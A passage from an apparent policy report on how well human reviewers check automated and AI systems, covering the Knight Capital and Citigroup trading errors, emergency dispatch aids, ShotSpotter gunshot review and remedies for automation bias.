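Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of the malfunction.

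If those positions built up evenly and all passed through the account, they would have exceeded its $2 million limit in less than a second. A hard block could have stopped the router then. Positions would have reached about $12 million by the time of an alert five seconds in, and around $300 million if a person then took two minutes to press a kill switch. That is far more than the block would have allowed, but less than a twentieth of what Knight accumulated. A slow human check can still prevent most of the harm if the person has a switch and clear instructions about when to use it.

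### Citigroup in London, 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of share-index units instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

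The trader did check the total, but in a field that was wrong that morning. A data feed had failed, and the system had replaced the missing index price with −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a $58 million sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, says 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft. The most useful warning would have been the soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million. It was triggered, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the total. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them.

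A second pop-up then asked for final confirmation and gave the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | None | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Trader overrides the soft warnings and confirms | None | $196 billion |
| Checks on entry to the trading system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
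| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $25 billion |
| Trader cancels at 9:10 | Everything unsold | $1.4 billion already sold |

Automatic controls stopped nearly all of the mistaken order, and the trading algorithm limited the damage further by spreading the sales over the day. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion, about 24 times what the trader had intended. A broad European share index fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the start of the sale, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

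Two teams should have noticed the problem before the trader did. The desk that normally monitored Citigroup's own algorithmic orders was on scheduled leave, so a desk that usually monitored clients' orders was covering. Within six seconds the system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the covering desk did not escalate them. Its staff were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market, and they phoned other trading desks and searched the news for the cause.

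A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. When nobody replied, the team followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07 by checking a separate risk system. Citigroup had a growing short position of about $800 million, when the trader expected a long position of more than $1 billion. The trader then needed several attempts and more than three minutes to cancel the order. As with the Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded, someone discovered the error by consulting a different source.

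#### Why the limits did not stop the order completely

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022. The London desk had none, and the FCA found that such a block would have cancelled the whole order before any of it reached the market.

London did have a hard limit on each company's shares within a basket, but at $2 billion it let through many orders that were far too large. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% so the control would trigger less often. Nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the incident.

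That history suggests that limits don't remove the need for human judgment, because people choose the limits. A busy desk has reasons to loosen them, since blocking a legitimate order loses money immediately, while a missing safeguard may cause no losses for years. Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup added a $4 billion basket limit in London, cut the limit for each share to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. The two regulators later fined it about £62 million in total.

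### Ignoring a warning is different from accepting bad advice

At Citigroup, the trader proposed the action and overrode the system's correct warnings. This reverses the usual pattern in automation bias, in which a person too readily accepts what a machine recommends.

The trader could not have considered 693 warnings that were off the screen, so this was not algorithm aversion, in which a person considers the advice and distrusts it. Knight's staff may not have read the emails at all. Their risk monitor also never raised an alarm, so their slowness after the market opened is closer to an omission error. That label fits only partly, because they saw the positions growing and did not know what to do about them.

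Training people to question software might help an analyst who accepts a chatbot's claim about a ship's cargo. But it could easily have made the Citigroup trader perform worse, by giving them another reason to dismiss the pop-up. Training traders to respect every warning would waste a lot of time if most warnings concern legitimate orders. If a trader sees 50 soft warnings a day and one in 10,000 marks a real mistake, they will see 11,000 warnings and about one mistake over 220 working days. Reading each warning for 30 seconds would take nearly 92 hours a year, so the trader is likely to get used to clicking through them.

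The PRA criticised Citigroup's pop-ups because traders could do that. ESMA now recommends that traders have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering details of the order. If Citigroup's system had asked the trader to retype the basket's value in dollars, the trader would probably have typed 58 million, and the software could have compared that with $444 billion. Retyping the value makes the trader state their intention separately, which clicking "OK" does not. It also takes time, so firms would have to reserve it for the few orders where a mistake would do serious damage.

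The Citigroup case includes one error of trust, in which the trader believed the field showing −58,000,000 even though other fields contradicted it. This resembles a commission error, but confirmation bias explains it equally well, because the trader already expected that number. A reviewer who checks only whether a figure looks right will miss any error that produces the expected figure.

### Whether professionals follow algorithmic advice

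Neither case shows how often professional traders and portfolio managers accept wrong recommendations. Both began with a human mistake that software then magnified, and regulators investigate spectacular failures like these. A portfolio manager who follows a bad recommendation to buy a share may just lose some money, which breaks no rule and looks like bad luck.

Investment firms could study the question more easily than armies, because they can usually see what happened to the price of a share that a manager decided not to buy. A firm would need to record the manager's own view, the software's recommendation and the final decision, preferably in that order. It could then compare the results of the trades the manager changed with the results the software's recommendations would have produced.

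It takes a long time to tell whether a manager's overrides improve on the software's recommendations, because chance often makes good advice lose money or bad advice make it. Suppose the overrides beat the recommendations 55% of the time, which would be valuable if it lasted. The firm would need nearly 400 independent overrides to distinguish that record from coin-tossing with the usual 95% confidence. A manager who overrides the software twice a week would take almost four years to make that many, and both the software and the market would probably have changed by then.

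Results from retail investors would be a poor substitute for results from professionals. A person who ignores an automated savings adviser is usually risking their own money, has no risk department and may not know how the adviser has performed. A professional works within an employer's limits, may be paid partly on results and may have to explain a loss to a manager. Having to explain losses could encourage professionals to follow the firm's model, because that is easier to defend, but a portfolio manager who always follows it may have trouble justifying a salary.

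### AI agents and the limits of watching

Regulators are now considering AI agents, which can choose and carry out a series of actions by themselves. In February 2026, industry participants told the Bank of England that human-in-the-loop arrangements were breaking down as firms used more AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down*). These firms have an interest in lighter checks, but the Bank has since said something similar.

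Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, discussed agents in trading and payments in a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). Euronext reported her as saying that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic". Computer Weekly reported that she also questioned whether rules not written for a particular technology would remain sufficient as AI improves.

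The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said on 1 April that firms had yet to deploy advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, according to Insurance Journal (2026). But the Bank told Parliament in a letter that the risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". The committee has asked for further work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

Price and size limits would apply to an AI agent's orders as they do to any others, but they are less suited to catching gradual changes in how the agent trades. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If a weekly update made a model's positions 1% larger each time, they would be about 68% larger after a year, and every order might still stay below its limit. Someone would have to compare the model with its original version to notice the change. Unlike watching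 alerts, that review does not need to happen at the speed of trading.

ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and wants supervisors to check that firms consider AI in their annual self-assessments. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, so the Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias does not apply. However, the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

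## Human checks in emergency dispatch

Emergency call-takers question callers and type in the answers, which provide most of the information the software uses to set a priority. Call-takers may also know something the software does not, such as how breathless a caller sounds. But if they misunderstand a caller, the software will compute the wrong priority, and checking that priority against the same answers will not uncover the mistake.

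Dispatch is also easier to study than war. Ambulance crews and hospitals soon find out how ill a patient was, and researchers have run randomised trials of decision aids with working dispatchers and real emergencies.

### How a call becomes a dispatch

British call handlers first screen for immediate threats to life. If they suspect a cardiac arrest, they can request an ambulance at once, according to *Using natural language processing in facilitating pre-hospital telephone triage of emergency calls*. Otherwise they ask more questions to work out how urgent the call is.

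*The accuracy of medical dispatch* describes two main types of dispatch system. The Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), used mainly in English-speaking countries, gives the call-taker scripted questions and produces a code. Criteria-based systems, common in Nordic and other European countries, rely more on the call-taker's experience to guide the interview.

MPDS codes have six levels, from OMEGA for the least urgent calls to ECHO for the most urgent. Each ambulance service decides what to send for each level. It might send a basic crew at normal speed to an ALPHA call and an advanced crew with lights and sirens to a DELTA call.

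NHS Pathways, the other system that British ambulance services use, runs a series of algorithms in which each answer determines the next question, until the software reaches a "disposition", which specifies the kind of care the caller needs and how soon. Call handlers on the NHS 111 advice line have no clinical training but can ask clinicians for help or pass them the call, according to *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*. They may hear that something is wrong but have little basis for overruling the software on a medical question.

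Ambulance services therefore have a second, slower check. According to *'Every day was a learning curve'*, a paramedic, nurse or doctor in the control room may review waiting low-priority calls. The reviewer has time because the patient is already in a queue. The reviewer can identify patients whom the software ranked too low, but the check doesn't cover ambulances that have already left for people who didn't need them.

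#### Whether overrides improve the priority

Neither MPDS nor NHS Pathways appears to have a regularly published national override rate. Such a rate would not show whether overrides helped, because that depends on how ill the patients were.

Researchers used a year of London ambulance data to study dispatchers' overrides of MPDS. They compared calls left at the recommended CHARLIE level with calls that dispatchers had raised to DELTA, looking at how often crews found a cardiac arrest and how often they took the patient to hospital as an emergency. They concluded that the protocol was more accurate and consistent than dispatchers' individual judgment. One of the researchers created MPDS, so an independent replication would be useful.

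The body that maintains MPDS still does not want services to forbid overrides. IAED Journal's *Green vs Yellow*, which cites the London research, points out that protocols work only with probabilities and that unusual cases occur. It recommends considering overrides within very specific guidelines. This is reasonable even if most overrides achieve nothing, because a needless upgrade usually does much less harm than a missed emergency. When every ambulance is busy, though, a needless upgrade can delay help for someone else.

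### Software that listens for cardiac arrest

A person in cardiac arrest needs chest compressions within minutes, and often only the caller can give them. The dispatcher first has to recognise the arrest, which is difficult because only about one in 100 emergency calls involves a cardiac arrest.

In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) tested software made by the Danish company Corti on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls. Copenhagen's dispatch centre had handled the calls in 2014, and 918 of them concerned a cardiac arrest.

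| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 772 (84.1%) | 665 (72.4%) |
| Median time to recognise an arrest | 44 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 20.9% | 33.0% |

The software found more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, but it also raised roughly 2,900 false alarms, compared with about 1,350 for the dispatchers. The dispatchers' figure is approximate because the researchers had to search written logs for signs that someone had wrongly suspected an arrest.

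The software recognised 117 cardiac arrests that the dispatchers missed. It missed 146, of which the dispatchers recognised only ten. Dispatchers could therefore do little to catch the arrests the software missed, but they could help much more by rejecting its false alarms.

A later analysis of the software's mistakes suggests one reason for the overlap. The software often missed a cardiac arrest when the caller described the symptoms misleadingly, said the patient was breathing normally or had trouble with the language, and a dispatcher listening to the same caller faces the same difficulties. The analysis is one of 18 studies reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026).

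#### The Copenhagen trial

The 2019 comparison suggested that dispatchers would recognise more arrests if the software alerted them. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested this on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019. Whenever the software flagged a possible arrest, a computer randomly showed or suppressed the alert to the dispatcher. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

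The main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the figures are compatible with alerts making recognition about two percentage points worse to seven points better. Recognition took an average of 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers gave instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with an alert and 61.9% without one, a difference that could also be due to chance.

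The timing suggests that the alert did not change what most dispatchers did. They recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after a visible alert, and 22 seconds after a suppressed alert would have appeared.

The software alone again detected a higher share of arrests than the dispatchers did, 85.0% compared with 77.5% across all 169,049 calls it processed. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in the trial, including the suppressed ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests.

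The alerts had little room to improve recognition in this trial. It included only cardiac arrests that the software had detected, and these seem to have been easier for people to recognise too. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them without alerts. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point improvement, but even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points. The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but it is only weak evidence that the alerts had no effect at all.

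Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and become better at recognising cardiac arrests without them. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that this could have improved the results of the group without alerts and hidden part of the alerts' benefit.

#### Whether the dispatchers trusted the software too little

Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests even though a correct alert was on their main screen. Blomberg and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to dispatchers not following alerts, and write that in hindsight they should have given the dispatchers more training. The software also gave no reasons for its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. A dispatcher who had just heard that the patient was breathing could not see why the software had predicted an arrest.

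Dispatchers who assumed that an alert was probably wrong were correct, because about 82% of the alerts were false. During the trial, the whole centre saw around five alerts a day, and about one of them was right. The dispatchers' response looks like the algorithm aversion found in laboratory experiments, but people in those experiments rejected correct advice.

Dispatchers may still have relied on the software too little, because an alert can be worth acting on even when it is probably wrong. An alert raised the probability that a call involved a cardiac arrest from less than 1% to about 18%, and a missed arrest can be fatal. But acting on every alert would have meant sending a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 more calls, about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Ambulance trips with lights and sirens would have risen by 2.7%. A service might accept this increase if it had ambulances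 to spare, but not if other emergencies were already waiting.

Besides sending an ambulance or ignoring the alert, the dispatchers could ask again whether the patient was awake and breathing. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers had raised the question of consciousness in 96% of the arrests they recognised but in 87% of those that only the software recognised. A false alert that prompted one more question would lengthen the call by a few seconds.

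The researchers removed calls with false alerts from the main analysis, so the trial measured whether dispatchers accept correct advice but cannot show how they handled false alerts. The recognition rates would look the same even if those alerts had persuaded dispatchers to send hundreds of unnecessary ambulances.

### Ranking patients when ambulances run short

Swedish dispatchers made much more use of a different aid. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) report MADLAD, a randomised trial that ran in two Swedish regions from 2021 to 2024. The trial covered cases where at least two low-priority patients were waiting when one ambulance became free.

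The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them. In half the cases, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the software was confident and in orange if it was not. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls and sent the ambulance.

The researchers judged the choice using the National Early Warning Score, which combines measurements such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. Ambulance crews usually took these measurements when they reached the patient. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the worst score, or if the patients tied.

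| How the first ambulance was assigned | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers without the aid | 62.5% |
| By dispatchers with the aid | 68.3% |
| By the aid when confident and by dispatchers otherwise (estimate) | 71.8% |
| By the aid every time (estimate) | 72.2% |

Dispatchers who saw the recommendation followed it in 80.9% of cases. Those who did not see it chose the recommended patient 54.0% of the time, so the recommendation seems to have changed the decision in about a quarter of cases.

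The dispatchers' overrides seem to have made the results worse. Dispatchers departed from the recommendation in about 126 of 660 cases. If the estimate for following it every time is right, these overrides led to about 26 fewer correct choices overall. But the score may not capture everything that matters. A nurse might reasonably put a patient in severe pain ahead of one with slightly worse measurements, and the trial would count that as an error.

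Showing dispatchers how confident the software was did not help them decide when to override it. They followed 81.7% of its confident recommendations and 80.3% of the others, even though the confident ones were right more often (78.5% against 67.4%). Yet the estimates in the table suggest that a service could leave all the less confident cases to dispatchers and lose almost no accuracy. Dispatchers would then concentrate on about half of the decisions.

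The aid may also have saved time. The median delay between including the patients in the trial and sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the aid and 202 seconds without it, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

The evidence for the improvement is fragile. Spangler and colleagues warn that the main result is so close to the threshold for statistical significance that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing measurements can move it to either side. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias. Some dispatchers may have repeated a comparison when the computer did not show them the recommendation, since 200 of the 350 comparisons the researchers excluded for breaking the protocol had started in the group that was not shown it. This weakens the trial, but it also suggests these dispatchers wanted the software's advice.

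The dispatchers' circumstances may help explain why they responded differently in Copenhagen and Sweden. In Copenhagen, the alerts were usually false and appeared while dispatchers were talking to frightened callers. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice, which was usually right, and could discuss it with a nurse. The patients had often been waiting for half an hour. The staff and tasks also differed, so the trials cannot show which difference mattered most, but they provide little evidence that dispatchers distrust algorithms in general.

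### One minute to confirm a gunshot

ShotSpotter, made by the American company SoundThinking, uses microphones on poles and street lights to detect gunfire. Software locates and classifies a bang, and then a company employee listens to the recording. The employee confirms or changes the classification in a review designed to take less than 60 seconds, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. In Chicago, a police analyst then passed the alert to the city's emergency communications office, which sent officers. In this process, only the company's reviewer had the job of deciding whether the sound was gunfire.

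A minute is long enough to play a short recording several times, but the recording may not be enough to tell whether the sound was a gunshot. Robert Maher, an expert on gunshot acoustics, said in the Associated Press article *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech* that some recordings are only a series of pings and that "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot". In a confidential manual, ShotSpotter told reviewers to consider the rhythm of the sound and whether its pattern looked like "a sideways Christmas tree".

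An emergency call from a witness would help, but often nobody calls. According to a police report cited by SoundThinking (2024), people in New York City do not report 75% to 80% of shootings to 911. This underreporting is also the main argument for having the system.

In 2021 the company said its reviewers disagreed with the software 10% of the time. It regards this as evidence that people improve the system, but the figure does not show whether the reviewers or the software were right. The company also claims 97% accuracy, which an analytics firm it hired has verified. That figure covers the whole system and does not isolate the reviewers' contribution. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist, told the Associated Press that the company should test whether the software and reviewer together outperform the software alone.

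Company policy may also affect how reviewers classify doubtful sounds. New York's police asked ShotSpotter not to send alerts for "probable gunfire", so reviewers had to choose between gunfire and something else. The manual presented this as training them to be decisive. Experts told the Associated Press that such guidance, combined with the time limit, could encourage reviewers to label doubtful sounds as gunshots.

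In 2020 ShotSpotter's software classified a sound in Chicago as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer quickly changed it to a gunshot. Prosecutors used the ShotSpotter data in a murder case against Michael Williams, who spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence. The dismissal does not establish what the sound was, so the reviewer may have been right. Even so, an override can have serious consequences for someone who never sees the reviewer's reasons. Chicago had settled with Williams by March 2026, and SoundThinking (2026) issued a statement on the settlement.

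In June 2022 the company stopped showing reviewers the software's confidence level, saying it wanted them to concentrate on features more closely linked to accurate decisions. This may make their judgment more independent, but it also removes a warning that could lead them to listen again before overriding a classification with a very high confidence level.

#### What Chicago's inspector general found

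*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined 50,176 alerts that reviewers had confirmed and police had answered between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. The records gave no outcome for 8,346 alerts, and excluding those raises the figure to 10.9%.

The other alerts may still have been real gunshots, because a person can fire a gun and leave before police arrive, and officers may not find the cartridge cases. Denver's police found cases for 6,672 of 25,217 alerts between 2020 and June 2026, or 26%, according to CBS News' *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (2026). That figure is a minimum for the share of alerts that were real gunshots. The true error rate could be almost anywhere between the company's 3% and the much higher rates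 that these police records allow.

A false alert can do more than waste an officer's time, because it sends police to a place where they expect to find someone with a gun. The Chicago Office of Inspector General linked 2.1% of alerts to at least one police stop. It also found evidence that frequent alerts in an area had changed how some officers perceived and treated people there. In some reports, officers cited the overall number of alerts in an area instead of a specific alert. A reviewer's mistakes could therefore add to suspicion of people who were nowhere near the sound that triggered the alert.

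In Kansas City, police were 15% more likely to classify ShotSpotter alerts than 911 calls as unfounded, and the system did not reduce the number of people shot, according to the National Institute of Justice's *I Studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*.

#### What cities have done since

Chicago switched the system off in September 2024. Police response times in the areas that had used it then improved by an average of 4.2 minutes, according to a University of Chicago analysis cited in CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. But the researchers have said they did not conclude that removing the system caused the improvement, CBS News' *Johnson administration tells Chicago City Council* reported in June 2026.

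In a non-binding referendum in November 2026, more than 72% of Chicago voters supported bringing back gunshot detection. Two weeks later the city council voted 43 to 7 to press for a new contract, according to CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand*. The mayor first wants to finish a pilot that tests the accuracy of competing systems. The pilot could also test the human reviewers if the city set off fireworks and safely fired guns at known times, then compared the software's classifications with the reviewers'.

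Denver is phasing out ShotSpotter by the end of 2026 but plans to invite new bids. Buchanan (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, that Phoenix had renewed its $6 million contract despite limited data on whether the technology works.

### AI that handles the call

Some American emergency centres have begun to let AI voice assistants answer non-urgent calls, such as noise complaints, and transfer urgent ones to a person. A dispatcher who receives only the transferred calls cannot notice an emergency that the assistant treated as a noise complaint. To catch these errors, someone would have to listen to a sample of the calls that the assistant did not transfer.

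Published research is far from settling whether such systems are safe. Lee and colleagues searched for studies from January 2021 to August 2026 and found 18, of which only two were randomised trials, the ones in Copenhagen and Sweden. Eleven developed a model and tested it on past data, but none of these tested it on independent data from elsewhere.

Two studies used large language models for their main task, and neither involved real patients. In the first, GPT-4o Mini chose which of several ambulance requests was most urgent. It agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% of the time when the paramedics were unanimous. The model therefore did best where a human reviewer would have been least likely to need help. In the second study, AI agents played both the dispatcher and the caller, and physicians judged the advice appropriate in 91% of the simulated cases. These models are much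 weaker than those available in late 2026, but a newer model would still need testing with callers who panic, mumble or leave the phone.

#### The EU's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it is meant to evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances, or set the priority of those dispatches. Systems for triaging emergency patients are also high-risk. The Copenhagen and Swedish aids both seem to fall into the high-risk class. The duties for such systems have the same disputed starting date as those for recruitment and benefits software.

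A scripted protocol may fall outside the Act, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. The Act could then impose strict duties on an ambulance service for a tool that occasionally flags a possible cardiac arrest, but none for the protocol that sets the priority of every call. The protocol's rules can at least be inspected, but a call-taker can accept a wrong code from simple rules as readily as from a neural network.

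Suppliers can also seek an exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions. Citing the Copenhagen trial, in which dispatchers behaved much the same with or without alerts, would probably not win a supplier this exemption. It covers limited roles such as preparatory tasks, and the purpose of the alerts was to influence dispatchers.

Article 14 of the Act warns about automation bias but not about relying on a system too little. In Copenhagen, a warning about over-reliance could have given dispatchers another reason to ignore the alerts, including the 22 correct ones they saw for cardiac arrests they failed to recognise.

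## Whether training, design and staffing can make fast review effective

Organisations can train reviewers better, redesign what they see or give them more time. Training takes hours before anyone starts work, some screen designs add seconds to every decision, and longer checks need more staff. A remedy that works in a benefits office may therefore be useless to a Patriot missile crew with a minute to decide.

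### Warning people about failures or letting them experience some

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the aid makes mistakes. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared such a warning alone with a warning plus first-hand experience of the aid's failures. Twenty-four engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised the alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during training.

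In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the second group learned in training, where a first failure harms nobody.

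The lesson did not carry over to a different kind of error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and the groups barely differed. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, people who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. Dispatchers who practise only on false alerts may therefore get no better at noticing emergencies their software misses.

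Experiencing failures also makes later work slower. Students who had experienced missed alarms looked up about 19 readings a minute while the system was running normally, compared with 14 for the others. Checking does not always help either, because a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it.

Some instruction reduces errors. Skitka gave 144 students different instructions before a version of the simulated flight task. Students told they could verify the aid's directions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. Telling students they must verify made no significant difference (3.31), and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each direction. Students who were also taught what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them, followed only 2.59 wrong directions, but the lesson did not reduce their omission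 errors.

This need not contradict Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They can still reduce it. Skitka's best-instructed students followed 43% of the wrong directions, down from 64%.

The students also took the test soon after the lesson, and the lesson's effect may fade. Spatola found that people came to rely more on AI that gave them direct answers than on AI that helped them deliberate. That reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors when the AI later gave wrong guidance.

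*AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, recommends that the Pentagon teach operators, commanders and technical staff how such systems fail. The West Point results suggest that military training may already help. Bahner's experiment implies that staff should also practise with each kind of failure, because hearing about failures helped much less.

### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

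People may check more carefully if they expect to have to explain their decisions. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked participants in simulated flights to justify their strategies and results. These participants made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall, according to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006).

Accountability had a weaker effect on professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues held pilots in a simulator accountable in the way an airline would, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots already answer for their decisions at work, so the experimenters' demands may have added little. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

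If reviewers must write a report only when they reject a recommendation, accepting it becomes the easy choice. A fairer method is to ask them to explain a random sample of both approvals and rejections. A reviewer who handles 40 cases an hour and takes five minutes to explain one in 50 of them would spend about four minutes an hour on explanations.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a specific person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement that relies on AI-generated targets. Accountability could encourage more careful checking if that person controls the pace and the staffing. But a person who has only 20 seconds and a summary would be blamed for errors they had little chance to prevent, which Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

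### Adding a second reviewer

Adding a second person to monitor the instruments did little to reduce errors in Skitka's experiment. The half of the crews that had both a pilot and a co-pilot made about as many errors of each kind as people working alone. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so the result is weaker evidence about a second reviewer with nothing else to do.

Part of the reason may be "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort in a group. In an experiment Skitka cites, people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. For this reason, Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, and thinks people may come to treat the computer as another member of the group and pass responsibility to it.

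A second reviewer adds much only if the two reviewers work independently, so the organisation has to hide the first reviewer's answer from the second and preferably give the second a different source of information.

An organisation can also give each reviewer a different job. Gaube and colleagues describe an arrangement where an operator monitors single outputs, a specialist reviews borderline cases and developers study the system's behaviour over time. This way, none of them can assume that someone else is doing the same work.

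### Changing what reviewers see and when they see it

Some changes to a screen save time. Cummings points out that the display on USS Vincennes did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare altitudes from different moments and calculate the change during a battle. Showing the rate of climb would have made it much harder to believe that the airliner was descending. After Minab, the military added warnings about old intelligence to Maven, which could also shorten a check if they show the reviewer which record is in doubt.

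CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* draws a similar lesson from aviation, where interfaces contributed to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends consistent design, particularly for systems that people will keep using through several upgrades.

#### Slowing people down

Other designs are meant to make people think before they see the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click to ask for it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

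| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion after an answer, a click or a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The slower designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without any AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have done slightly worse on the meals the AI got right. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%.

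When the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, the number of errors corrected is about equal to the number of good decisions spoiled. With an AI that is wrong once in 100, the same changes would correct about one error in every 500 cases and spoil around 25 good decisions. People might respond differently to a better AI, and the five points are too uncertain to rely on. Still, an organisation that adds a delay should measure how much good advice its reviewers begin to reject.

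The three slower designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the quickest, clicking to see the suggestion, might work as well as the others. But the experiment may have been too small to reveal a difference. If reviewers must make their own judgment before seeing the suggestion, the aid can save them time mainly on searching. A 30-second wait on 600 recommendations an hour would take up five hours of reviewers' time every hour, unless they could do other work while waiting.

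Users' opinions are a poor guide to which design to buy. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more and liked using it more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

#### Explaining the recommendation or leaving it out

An explanation can make a check quicker, but reviewers may accept it without reading it. Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford's AI institute, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, particularly when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output. Two dated photographs with a new fence outlined in red would probably meet the first condition, but a list of 30 weighted factors behind a claim that a man belongs to an armed group probably would not.

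Designers can also have software search for options without recommending one. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested this on a planned system for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. Sixty-four students used a printed table to choose which missile to send to a new target, once with the computer's ranking of the candidates and once without it. For half of the students, extra intelligence that the computer could not take into account made its top choice wrong.

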